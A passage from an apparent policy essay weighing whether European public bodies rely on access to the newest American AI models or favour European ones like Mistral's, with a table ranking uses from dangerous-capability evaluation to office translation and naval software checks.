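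|---|---|---|---|
| Judging how dangerous a new model is | Very large | Small | Access |
| Searching widely used open-source code | Large | Small | Access |
| Searching the grid company's own code | Large | Small if it has saved the results | Access, with strict terms on records |
| Watching a hospital's network at night | Moderate | Large without a fallback | Access, once a fallback works |
| Translating and summarising office documents | Small | Moderate | Independence |
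| Planning and communications in wartime | Varies | Very large | Independence |

Evaluation is the clearest case for access. An agency can't find out what Mythos can do to a substation by testing Mistral's model, and if it loses access to Mythos halfway through, it can finish the evaluation later. Searching open-source code has the further advantage of exposing no secrets, because the code is already public.

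Europe can put independence first in office work. A ministry that translates letters hardly needs the newest model, so it would lose little quality by using a European or open one. Contracts for this work would also give Mistral the steady income that Mensch and Macron are asking for. Public bodies could move the work to European suppliers now, without waiting for a European model as capable as Mythos or making any hospital less safe.

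The hardest cases are uses that would gain a lot from the newest model but also lose a lot if access were cut off, such as a navy searching its ships' control software for flaws. The calculation about months helps little here, because the navy may prefer to run a weaker model on its own machines even if that model misses some flaws. In peacetime, the navy could miss fewer by using an American model to check the commercial software its ships share with merchant vessels.
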